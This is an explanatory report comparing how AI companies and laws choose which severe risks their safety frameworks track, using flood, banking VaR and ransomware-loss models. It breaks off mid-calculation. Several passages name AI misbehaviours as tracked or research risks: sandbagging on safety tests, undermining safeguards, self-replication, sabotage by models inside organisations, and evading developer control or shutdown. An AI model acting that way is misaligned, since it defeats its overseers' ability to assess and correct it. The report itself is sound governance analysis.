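# How AI safety frameworks choose which risks to measure, and how to keep track of the rest

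## What safety frameworks do, and what it means to leave a risk out

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies concentrate on a few possible causes of catastrophe, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. For each of these, the company defines a level of ability that would concern it, tests new models against that level, and promises stronger protections if a model reaches it. A tracked risk is one with a threshold and a required assessment, and an omitted risk is one without them. The company may handle an omitted risk under another policy, or nobody may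 be handling it.

### Where frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. This left out smaller harms, as well as large harms to which AI only contributes. OpenAI followed within months with a trial framework built around evaluations in several risk categories.

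Governments then took up the practice. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it chose the thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The commitments don't list the severe risks that need thresholds, so each company could draw up its own list, with advice from governments and others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, and their lists differ.

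Frameworks have since gained some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, developers can show that they meet their legal duties by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear. Companies have rewritten their frameworks with these laws in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the newer frameworks are more comprehensive but sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

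### From threat model to decision

A typical framework runs through five steps. Biological weapons, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats them, make a convenient example.

1. The company writes a threat model, which describes a route from an AI system to a particular harm and names who or what causes it and how. In OpenAI's version, someone with only basic technical training gets enough help from a model to create a known biological threat, and terrorist attacks become more likely.
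2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to such a novice, over and above the tools available in 2021.
3. It evaluates the model. OpenAI runs automated tests on the stages of making a biological weapon and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. Expert testing or laboratory studies can follow.
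4. It applies safeguards. These might include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, restricting access, and protecting the model from theft.
5. It decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Not every company follows this scheme closely. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report analyses the risk that remains for each threat model after safeguards and gives an overall assessment. Anthropic still has to start from a set of threat models.

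Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that planning, the stage at which an organisation sets the scope of its risk management, determines which kinds of impact get attention later. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows this unusually clearly. If a model reaches none of the capability levels on Google's list, Google will treat it as posing an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment. Google's reason is that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

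That inference seems reasonable for the scenarios Google has worked through, which cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models (models whose aims conflict with what people want from them). It is much weaker for other scenarios, because a model could pass every test on the list and still have the abilities they require. Google writes that it continues to look for other risk domains and that its other policies address other risks. The acceptance rule is therefore about as reliable as that search and those policies.

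### Risk, proxies and expected harm

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in everyday speech. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from an international standard, in which risk combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm.

Suppose the owner of a house beside a river estimates a 1% chance each year that the river will flood her cellar and cause £20,000 of damage. Rainfall in the hills is a risk factor, meaning a variable that affects the likelihood or size of a loss or harm. She can't measure next winter's flood, so she reads a water gauge at a bridge upstream. The gauge reading is a proxy, something she measures in place of the thing she cares about because it is easier to measure. It is useful as long as the water at the bridge and the water at her house rise together.

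Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added over all the harms considered:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

For the river alone this gives 0.01 × £20,000, or £200 a year. But the house also has old plumbing, and if a pipe has a 4% chance each year of bursting and doing £5,000 of damage, that adds another £200, for a total of £400. An owner who thinks only about the river is in effect treating the chance of a burst as zero. A more accurate river gauge won't correct that, because it measures only the river.

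AI companies rarely calculate expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes risk estimates for advanced AI as mostly qualitative. Where numbers exist, they often come from experts, because there is little historical data. Companies mostly measure capability, and Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model rather than its output. For example, a high score on a biology test doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed. Expected harm is still a useful idea, if only for asking whether an omitted risk is small compared with the tracked ones or larger than all of them.

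### Excluded, unmeasured and unrecognised risks

A company can leave a risk out of its safety framework because it decided to, because it does not yet know how to measure the risk, or because nobody there has thought of it. These cases may look the same from outside, since the framework has no threshold for the risk in any of them. They need very different remedies, though, and a reviewer who mistakes one for another will probably ask for the wrong thing.

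Persuasion is a clear example of a risk excluded by decision. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it judged that persuasion risks did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Better tests would not have changed this decision, because OpenAI did not base it on a lack of tests. Someone who disagrees has to argue that the threshold for severity is wrong, that persuasion meets it, or that the other policies don't address the risk as OpenAI intends. The decision also needs to be reviewed from time to time, since reasoning that was sound in 2025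 may not remain so.

Much the same subject came back thirteen months later as a risk in scope but unmeasured. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document includes "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It also suggests that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release. That could well be right, since the success of an influence campaign depends on audiences and social media accounts as well as on the model. But monitoring needs a trigger level too, or nobody will know when the risk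 has become unacceptable.

The remedy for an unmeasured risk is to work on measuring it, and to use a rough estimate and a cautious assumption in the meantime. Sometimes the obstacle is access to information rather than science. OpenAI says it moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked categories partly because people outside classified research cannot fully study them. More research at OpenAI would not remove that obstacle, but cooperation with a government might.

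It is hard to give a real example of an unrecognised risk, because anyone who can describe the risk has already recognised it, so this example is invented. Suppose that thousands of firms let AI agents built on the same model handle their purchasing. A false report of a shortage circulates, and each agent responds with an order that is sensible on its own, but together the orders empty the warehouses of an important medicine. If all of a company's threat models begin with an attacker or a disobedient model, its staff would have no reason to test for this, because it involves neither.

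Nobody can design a test for a risk, or contest its exclusion, until somebody has thought of it. To find such risks, some developers study how people use their models after release, or consult experts from fields outside the domains they already cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The study scored written commitments rather than practice, so companies may have been searching more than they had promised to. Several have since revised their frameworks.

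These cases can overlap. OpenAI makes measurability one of its conditions for tracking a risk, so a risk that nobody can measure is also formally excluded. One useful test in doubtful cases is whether adding the risk to the framework would take a better argument, which makes it excluded, or a better way to measure it, which makes it unmeasured.

### What banks call model risk

Banks have been making decisions with incomplete models for much longer than AI companies have, sometimes at great cost. They call the danger model risk, meaning the possibility of harm from decisions based on a wrong, incomplete or misused model. American supervisors issued guidance on it in 2011 and replaced that text in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Incomplete models are the most relevant here, because a model's arithmetic can be correct and the model can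 still mislead by omitting something important.

Value at risk, or VaR, shows how this happens. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. If L is the loss over one day, the 99% one-day VaR is the amount for which

P(L ≤ VaR) = 99%

If losses follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then

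VaR ≈ 2.33σ

If the standard deviation is £1 million, VaR is about £2.33 million. The bank can expect to lose more than that on roughly one day in a hundred, or two or three trading days a year. VaR doesn't measure how much the bank might lose on those days.

The bank has to get σ from somewhere, and it usually builds it up from risk factors. Take a portfolio whose value depends on share prices and on an exchange rate. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of daily losses from share prices, σ₂ the same for the exchange rate, and ρ the correlation between the two sets of losses. Then

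σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Now suppose the bank's model includes only share prices. The bank will report a VaR of 2.33σ₁, which doesn't depend on σ₂ or ρ, so no change in the exchange rate can alter the result. If each factor contributes £1 million and the two are uncorrelated, the true VaR is about £3.3 million, but the bank reports £2.33 million. If the exchange-rate contribution grows to £10 million, the true VaR rises to about £23.4 million, and the bank still reports £2.33 million. Some banks replay past market movements instead of assuming a bell curve, but they have the same problem if they replay only the factors they have chosen.

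Leaving out a risk factor can make VaR too high as well as too low. If the exchange rate tends to produce gains when share prices produce losses, ρ is negative, and leaving the exchange rate out can make the portfolio look riskier than it is. Expected harm, by contrast, is a sum of terms that are all zero or more, so leaving one out can make the total too small but never too large.

Banks can also detect a missing risk factor by counting the days when losses exceed the reported VaR, a check that AI companies mostly lack. In the example with two equal factors, losses would exceed it on about five days in a hundred instead of one, and a bank that kept count would probably notice within a year. The check fails if the missing factor stays constant for a long time and then moves suddenly, as an exchange rate can when a government stops holding it fixed. Catastrophic risks from AI are closer to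 this second case, because the harms in the threat models are rare or have never occurred. With too few events to count, an AI company has to look for omissions in its list of threat models instead.

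## How companies and laws choose which risks to cover

AI companies choose which risks to track before they test anything, and their criteria vary. They agree that a risk should be very large and that AI should add to it, but OpenAI also requires a way to test for the risk, while Anthropic is willing to work from rough estimates. Companies also disagree with legislators about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's threshold for financial damage is more than a hundred times California's.

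### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI starts from capabilities. If it judges that something a model can do presents a real risk of severe harm, it may make that ability a Tracked Category, which brings regular testing and a capability threshold. The risk has to meet five conditions:

1. It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
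3. It is severe, meaning that at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
4. It is net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 and without advanced AI.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI took some of this from Meta's framework, and presented it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a way to focus on the risks that matter most. The conditions date from April 2025. OpenAI had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. But it was still applying the April 2025 version in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

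Some of the conditions are broader than they sound. For example, an outcome counts as net new if AI changes its scale, its cost or the kind of person who can achieve it. Fraud is old, but one person defrauding a million people at once would qualify. Most serious misuse of AI would probably meet this condition, because AI helps criminals largely by making old crimes cheaper or bigger.

The measurability condition also applies to a model's ability, not to the harm that ability could cause. For example, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research. It describes the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" whose consequences may be hard to predict, but it can still test how well a model does research. A risk can therefore meet the condition even if nobody can estimate how much harm would follow from a high score.

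A capability that falls short of the five conditions can become a Research Category instead. There are currently five of these:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means doing worse on a safety test than the model would do in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources
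- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI puts a capability here if the company can't yet measure it rigorously, or if the capability causes no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against other risks, as sandbagging could.

For a Tracked Category, OpenAI tests every new model that might plausibly reach a threshold. It won't deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. For a Research Category, the company promises to develop threat models, work on better measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists possible responses, such as assuming a cautious upper limit for a model's true ability if the model sandbags. But no Research Category has a threshold that would stop a release on its own, so these categories are omitted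 risks in the sense used here.

### How other developers choose

Anthropic weighs risks against one another rather than requiring each to meet a fixed set of conditions. It explains its criteria in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It looks first for risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. It also looks for risks that AI has a clear role in creating, beyond the role of other technologies and background conditions. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern.

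The combination of damage and likelihood is the expected harm of the previous section, and Anthropic defines it in the same way. Sometimes it makes a rough estimate, and sometimes it reasons informally about which threats would score highest. One of its estimates concerns sabotage, in which an AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions. Suppose that some other catastrophe has probability p and size h, so that its expected harm is ph. If sabotage raises the probability by half, to 1.5p, it adds

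1.5ph − ph = 0.5ph

This is half the expected harm of the catastrophe, even if the sabotage does no damage of its own. A method based on expected harm can therefore give high priority to something that only makes other risks worse. OpenAI includes several such abilities in its Research Categories.

Anthropic also considers whether work on a threat would help with other threats, and how much warning the threat would give. Warning matters because a company that can't see a danger building up has to prevent it rather than respond to it.

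Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from July 2026, also sets a minimum list. Every Risk Report must state the selection criteria and cover at least four threat models: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons. The August 2026 Risk Report covers these under three headings. The list leaves out cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for them. Anthropic handles them mainly through its threat intelligence work, which monitors how attackers use AI. Two companies with rather similar ideas about severity and the role of AI therefore have different lists, which suggests that the choice of risks depends a good deal on judgement.

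Google's published reasoning is simpler. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity and reserves its strictest governance for the most critical threats. Its framework sets "critical capability levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company does more to prevent it. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some domains in April 2026, and was the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July.

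The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features of the risks for which frameworks are most useful. AI must make the risk worse than existing tools do, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible pathway to it, and the harm must be instantaneous or potentially irreversible. OpenAI's conditions are similar but also include measurability. The Forum accepts that an unlikely risk can be credible, but it warns developers against becoming too speculative.

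| Who chooses | What a risk needs in order to qualify | Large-scale manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | All five conditions, including a usable test of capability | Left out since April 2025 |
| Anthropic | High likelihood and damage, a clear role for AI, and a scenario that holds up against history | Not among its listed threat models |
| Google DeepMind | A heightened risk of severe harm at some level of capability | Included since September 2025 |
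| Frontier Model Forum | Four features, none of them measurability | Outside the three domains on which it sees consensus emerging |

### One risk under each rule

Large-scale manipulation is a useful test case because these organisations have reached different conclusions about it. In one hypothetical threat model, a foreign government uses an AI model to hold private conversations with five million voters through fake accounts in the six months before a national election, and this changes the result.

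This is plausible under OpenAI's conditions because the pathway is easy to describe. It is probably also net new. Governments have long run influence campaigns, but holding five million personal conversations in 2021 would have needed an enormous staff.

It is doubtful that this risk can be measured well. Researchers can ask people to talk to a model and count how many change their minds. If one participant in a hundred changed their vote, that would imply 50,000 votes among five million voters, enough to decide a very close election but not most others. Real voters might also ignore the messages, or the other side might run its own campaign. It is therefore a matter of opinion whether such a test "closely tracks" the harm.

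Severity is the hardest condition for this scenario to meet. Nobody dies and nothing is destroyed, so a changed election counts only if it leads to something such as a war or an economic collapse. The scenario may or may not meet the last condition, because the campaign takes months but a country may have no way to reverse an election result.

Anthropic's criteria have no such obstacle at the start, because "damage" need not mean deaths or financial losses. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as including the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a series of manipulated elections might cause. The comparison with history would matter more, because if past influence campaigns changed few votes, the scenario would lose priority unless there was good reason to think that personal conversations work better than posts and advertisements. Anthropic applies its criteria in detail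 to the threat models it selected, but the appendix doesn't go through the candidates it rejected, so outsiders can only guess which criterion kept manipulation off the list.

Google's risk document covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this ability, including some with human participants. Eight months later, OpenAI still described the ability as too new for a settled approach.

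The Frontier Model Forum sees consensus emerging on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. It attributes this partly to governments everywhere recognising the risks that frameworks cover, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. Manipulation could well be one of those other risks. Almost everyone agrees that a nerve agent is dangerous, but people in different countries or political parties disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. This disagreement makes it harder to agree on a threshold, although it does not reduce the harm.

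### When nobody can measure a severe risk

Requiring that a risk be measurable affects some risks much more than others. Suppose that risk A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, which is an expected harm of 10 deaths a year. A company has a good test for the AI ability behind it. Risk B would also kill 10,000 people, but experts put its yearly probability anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, so its expected harm is between 10 and 200 deaths a year, and nobody has a test for it. A company that ranked risks by expected harm would put B above A or level with it, whichever expert's estimate it used, but OpenAI's rule would allow OpenAI to track only A.

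Nuclear weapons are close to a real example. When OpenAI moved them to a Research Category, it cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and the secrecy that prevents full study outside government. The physical barriers suggest that the probability of harm is low, which is a good reason to give the risk less attention. Secrecy makes the risk harder to assess and is no evidence of how likely the harm is, yet under the five conditions it counts against tracking in the same way.

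There is still a reasonable case for the condition, because a threshold has no effect unless someone can tell when a model has reached it. Without a test, a company would have to hold back every model or find some other reason to release each one, and in a competitive industry it would usually find a reason to release. Such a threshold might reassure the public without protecting anyone. OpenAI would also say that a Research Category keeps the risk under study and funds work that could produce a test.

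A company can keep a threshold that it has difficulty measuring, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic writes that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July 2026, but it kept the risk on the list. It also ranks novel biological weapons as a priority while calling that threat model inherently uncertain. Its policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control, rather than a fixed test. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

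The two companies also treat ignorance in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic thinks a threat deserves more attention in advance if it would give little early warning, while OpenAI won't track a capability that it can't measure. Not seeing signs of an attack is slightly different from not being able to test a model for a capability, but the same risks will often involve both.

A company also has some control over what it can measure, because tests have to be funded. If it invests little in measuring a risk, it can truthfully report that it has no good test. OpenAI's Research Categories partly guard against this by committing the company to work on measuring the risks they cover. But OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category, so it made no such commitment for persuasion under the framework.

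### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 trial framework, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. When it dropped the category in April 2025, its main reason was severity, as the previous section described. It added that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, and its support for legislation on the subject in Florida and California. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users emotionally.

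The argument from severity is consistent with OpenAI's definition. An advantage of the definition is that a company can compare very different risks in deaths and dollars, whereas there is no agreed unit for damage to a democracy. But a purely political harm, however large, then qualifies only if someone can trace it to deaths or economic losses. A reader who thinks losing free elections would be a catastrophe in itself will disagree with the definition, and no evidence about how well models persuade people will change that.

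OpenAI is also more willing to count indirect harm for self-improvement than for persuasion. Faster AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them, and OpenAI accepts this as a pathway to severe harm. Persuasion could also lead to severe harm indirectly, for example if a false story set off a riot or a war. The self-improvement pathway may well be more likely, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison or go through the five conditions for persuasion one by one.

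The point about society-wide solutions seems weaker. It concerns who besides the company should act, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a reason to leave out other risks. Biological weapons remain a Tracked Category even though OpenAI's plan for models with Critical biological capability includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

OpenAI gave up a persuasion threshold that could have delayed a release. A ban on political campaigning lets the company act against customers who break it, but only after they have the model. OpenAI may have lost little if it is right that persuasion depends mostly on how people use a model. But the Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to find out before release whether a future model is far more persuasive than any human.

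### What the law puts on the list

European regulators took a different approach. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A signatory can't remove one of these risks just because there is no good test for it. It has to assess the risk as well as it can and then justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable.

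The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks through a structured process. They must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Act's definition of systemic risk is similarly broad and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. In principle, a company that finds a systemic risk beyond the four specified ones must assess it too.

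California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, with numerical thresholds. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

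The invented election campaign would fall outside this definition because it involves no deaths or property damage and a government directs it throughout. It would clearly fall within the European Code's fourth category, which is why a company that operates in both places has to address manipulation.

This is very likely why the subject returned to OpenAI's published policies in May 2026. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules, and the framework's four categories match the Code's. The framework describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which is close to the Code's wording. The Preparedness Framework still leaves persuasion out. OpenAI didn't announce that it had changed its mind about severity, and it didn't need to, because the Code doesn't use OpenAI's definition.

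The law has put manipulation on the list but has not yet led to a way of judging it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but not for manipulation. When it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it reviews the capability tiers in each category, but manipulation has no tiers to review. OpenAI does have tiers for loss of control, which cover abilities such as long autonomous work and evading detection, and it warns that most of them are exploratory and might change substantially. It could have published a rough tier for manipulation with the same warning, which would have given outsiders something to criticise.

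The duty to look for further risks has had even less visible effect. OpenAI reports that it has structured processes for identifying systemic risks, and then lists the four that the Code had already specified. It may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons, but the document names no rejected candidates, so readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

### How much harm counts as severe

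The published limits in the table differ widely. The table also includes the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the main dangers facing the country, for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum cites the register as an example of how governments define a catastrophe.

| Definition | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
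| UK National Risk Register, catastrophic event | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds of economic damage |
| Frontier Model Forum, catastrophic potential | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in one incident |

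If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's limit for people harmed is about 40 times California's. Its limit for financial damage is at least 200 times California's. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

Some harms could meet OpenAI's definition but not California's, because California counts each incident separately. For example, criminals could use a model in 100 unconnected attacks that each kill 40 people. The 4,000 deaths would be enough for OpenAI's definition if added together, but no single attack would reach California's limit. A long recession would also count as economic damage under OpenAI's definition, while California counts only damage to property or loss of property. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI restates the Californian limit as more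 than 50 deaths and omits serious injuries, which the law includes, so a reviewer should check the figures against the statute.

Anthropic has moved away from using figures to describe a catastrophe. Its first policy, in 2023, gave examples on the same scale as OpenAI's limit. It now uses the term "in its plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, and deals with California's limits in separate compliance documents. The new wording avoids arguments about whether 900 deaths are a catastrophe, but it makes it harder for an outsider to show that Anthropic has left out a risk it should cover.

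These differences matter most for medium-sized risks. For example, a risk whose worst plausible outcome is $20 billion of property damage is too small for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but large enough for the Frontier Model Forum. It is also 20 times California's threshold, though California would count it only if it came about in one of the ways the law describes. A company could leave such a risk out of its main framework and still have a legal duty to address it in a compliance document. To tell whether the company covers the risk, a reviewer has to read both documents and check that at least one attaches a test, a limit or a named safeguard to it.

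## Which risks get numbers, and what the numbers measure

Once AI companies have chosen which risks to track, most measure what their models can do and describe the resulting risk in words. Some researchers have estimated the harm itself, mainly for cyberattacks, which have a long history and usually do damage that can be measured in money. These estimates are more informative than a description but very uncertain, and readers can't tell from the final figure alone which assumptions produced it.

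### Four kinds of measurement

Discussions of AI risk often mix up four different measurements. All of them are possible for cyberattacks:

- A test score records how many tasks a model completed. For example, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite a score of 55% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, a set of puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions.
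- A capability threshold is a line that a company draws in advance. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- An estimate of uplift shows how much a model helps an attacker, compared with the tools the attacker already has. If a gang succeeds in 6% of its attacks without AI and 9% with it, the model has made success 1.5 times as likely.
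- An estimate of harm gives an amount of damage and a probability, such as a 10% chance that AI-assisted attacks will cost small firms more than $1 billion next year.

To score a model, a tester needs only the model itself. Estimating uplift also requires knowing how attackers work and what they find difficult, and estimating harm further requires figures for the attackers, their targets and the damage. A model with a high score may therefore add little harm if attackers already have good tools, while a model with a mediocre score may add a lot if it makes a common crime much cheaper to commit.

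Companies sometimes word a threshold in terms of uplift, which blurs the distinction. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is about the help a model gives a novice, but the company's evidence for it usually starts with automated test scores.

### Risk levels in words

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is a typical example of how a company uses a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement restated the threshold but gave no test score, no probability of an attack and no estimate of damage.

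OpenAI still took substantial precautions. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it monitored the model for risky actions whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. It announced all this within a day of reaching its conclusion. This speed is an advantage of thresholds, because a company that had to estimate the expected damage first might have needed months. But a threshold doesn't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, or whether they are sufficient.

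Anthropic assesses the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it rated both the risk of sabotage by AI models and the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons low, but "with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society.

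Anthropic supports these ratings with detailed arguments, and the ratings show which threat it is least sure about, but they are hard to use for much else. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people. One reader might take "very low but not negligible" to mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year. Another might take it to mean 1 in 100,000, or 10 expected deaths a year. Both could accept Anthropic's rating while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of 100. A year without a catastrophe would not show which reader was right, because both would expect no catastrophe that year.

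Anthropic also aims to assess both the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The second risk could be much larger, but the summary of the Risk Report has only one rating for each threat.

Semi-quantitative estimation, as Touzet and colleagues call it, is a middle course between words and exact figures. An organisation sorts risks into categories and attaches numbers to the categories, as the UK government does in its National Risk Register, which places dangers on a grid of likelihood and impact. If Anthropic defined "very low" as a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, it would claim little extra precision, but readers would know what they were agreeing or disagreeing with.

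### From a test score to a loss in dollars

SaferAI, a research organisation, has led one of the first systematic attempts to estimate harm from test scores. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
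3. Estimate each factor without AI, to get a baseline.
4. Choose tests that might indicate how far AI would change each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine these estimates, and the experts' uncertainty about them, into a range for the annual loss.

There are four main factors. If N is the number of attackers, A the number of attacks each makes in a year, P the probability that an attack succeeds and D the damage from a successful attack, then

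expected annual loss = N × A × P × D

The team applied the method to cyberattacks. It started with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack, and reduced them to nine scenarios, favouring those that were realistic, already common, and likely to change with AI. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing weapons designs.

The team published its full working for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. A gang of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. It copies the company's data, encrypts its files, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. To succeed, the gang has to complete every step in the table below. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The team estimated the probabilities from industry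 reports and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed them.

| Step | What the gang has to do | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own software there | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find the important files and systems | 85% | 70–95% |
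| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather sensitive data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a 6.4% chance of success. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are ten such gangs, that each makes 200 attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of that is the cost of recovery, and about $165,000 is ransom, averaged over the victims who pay and those who don't. The baseline is therefore

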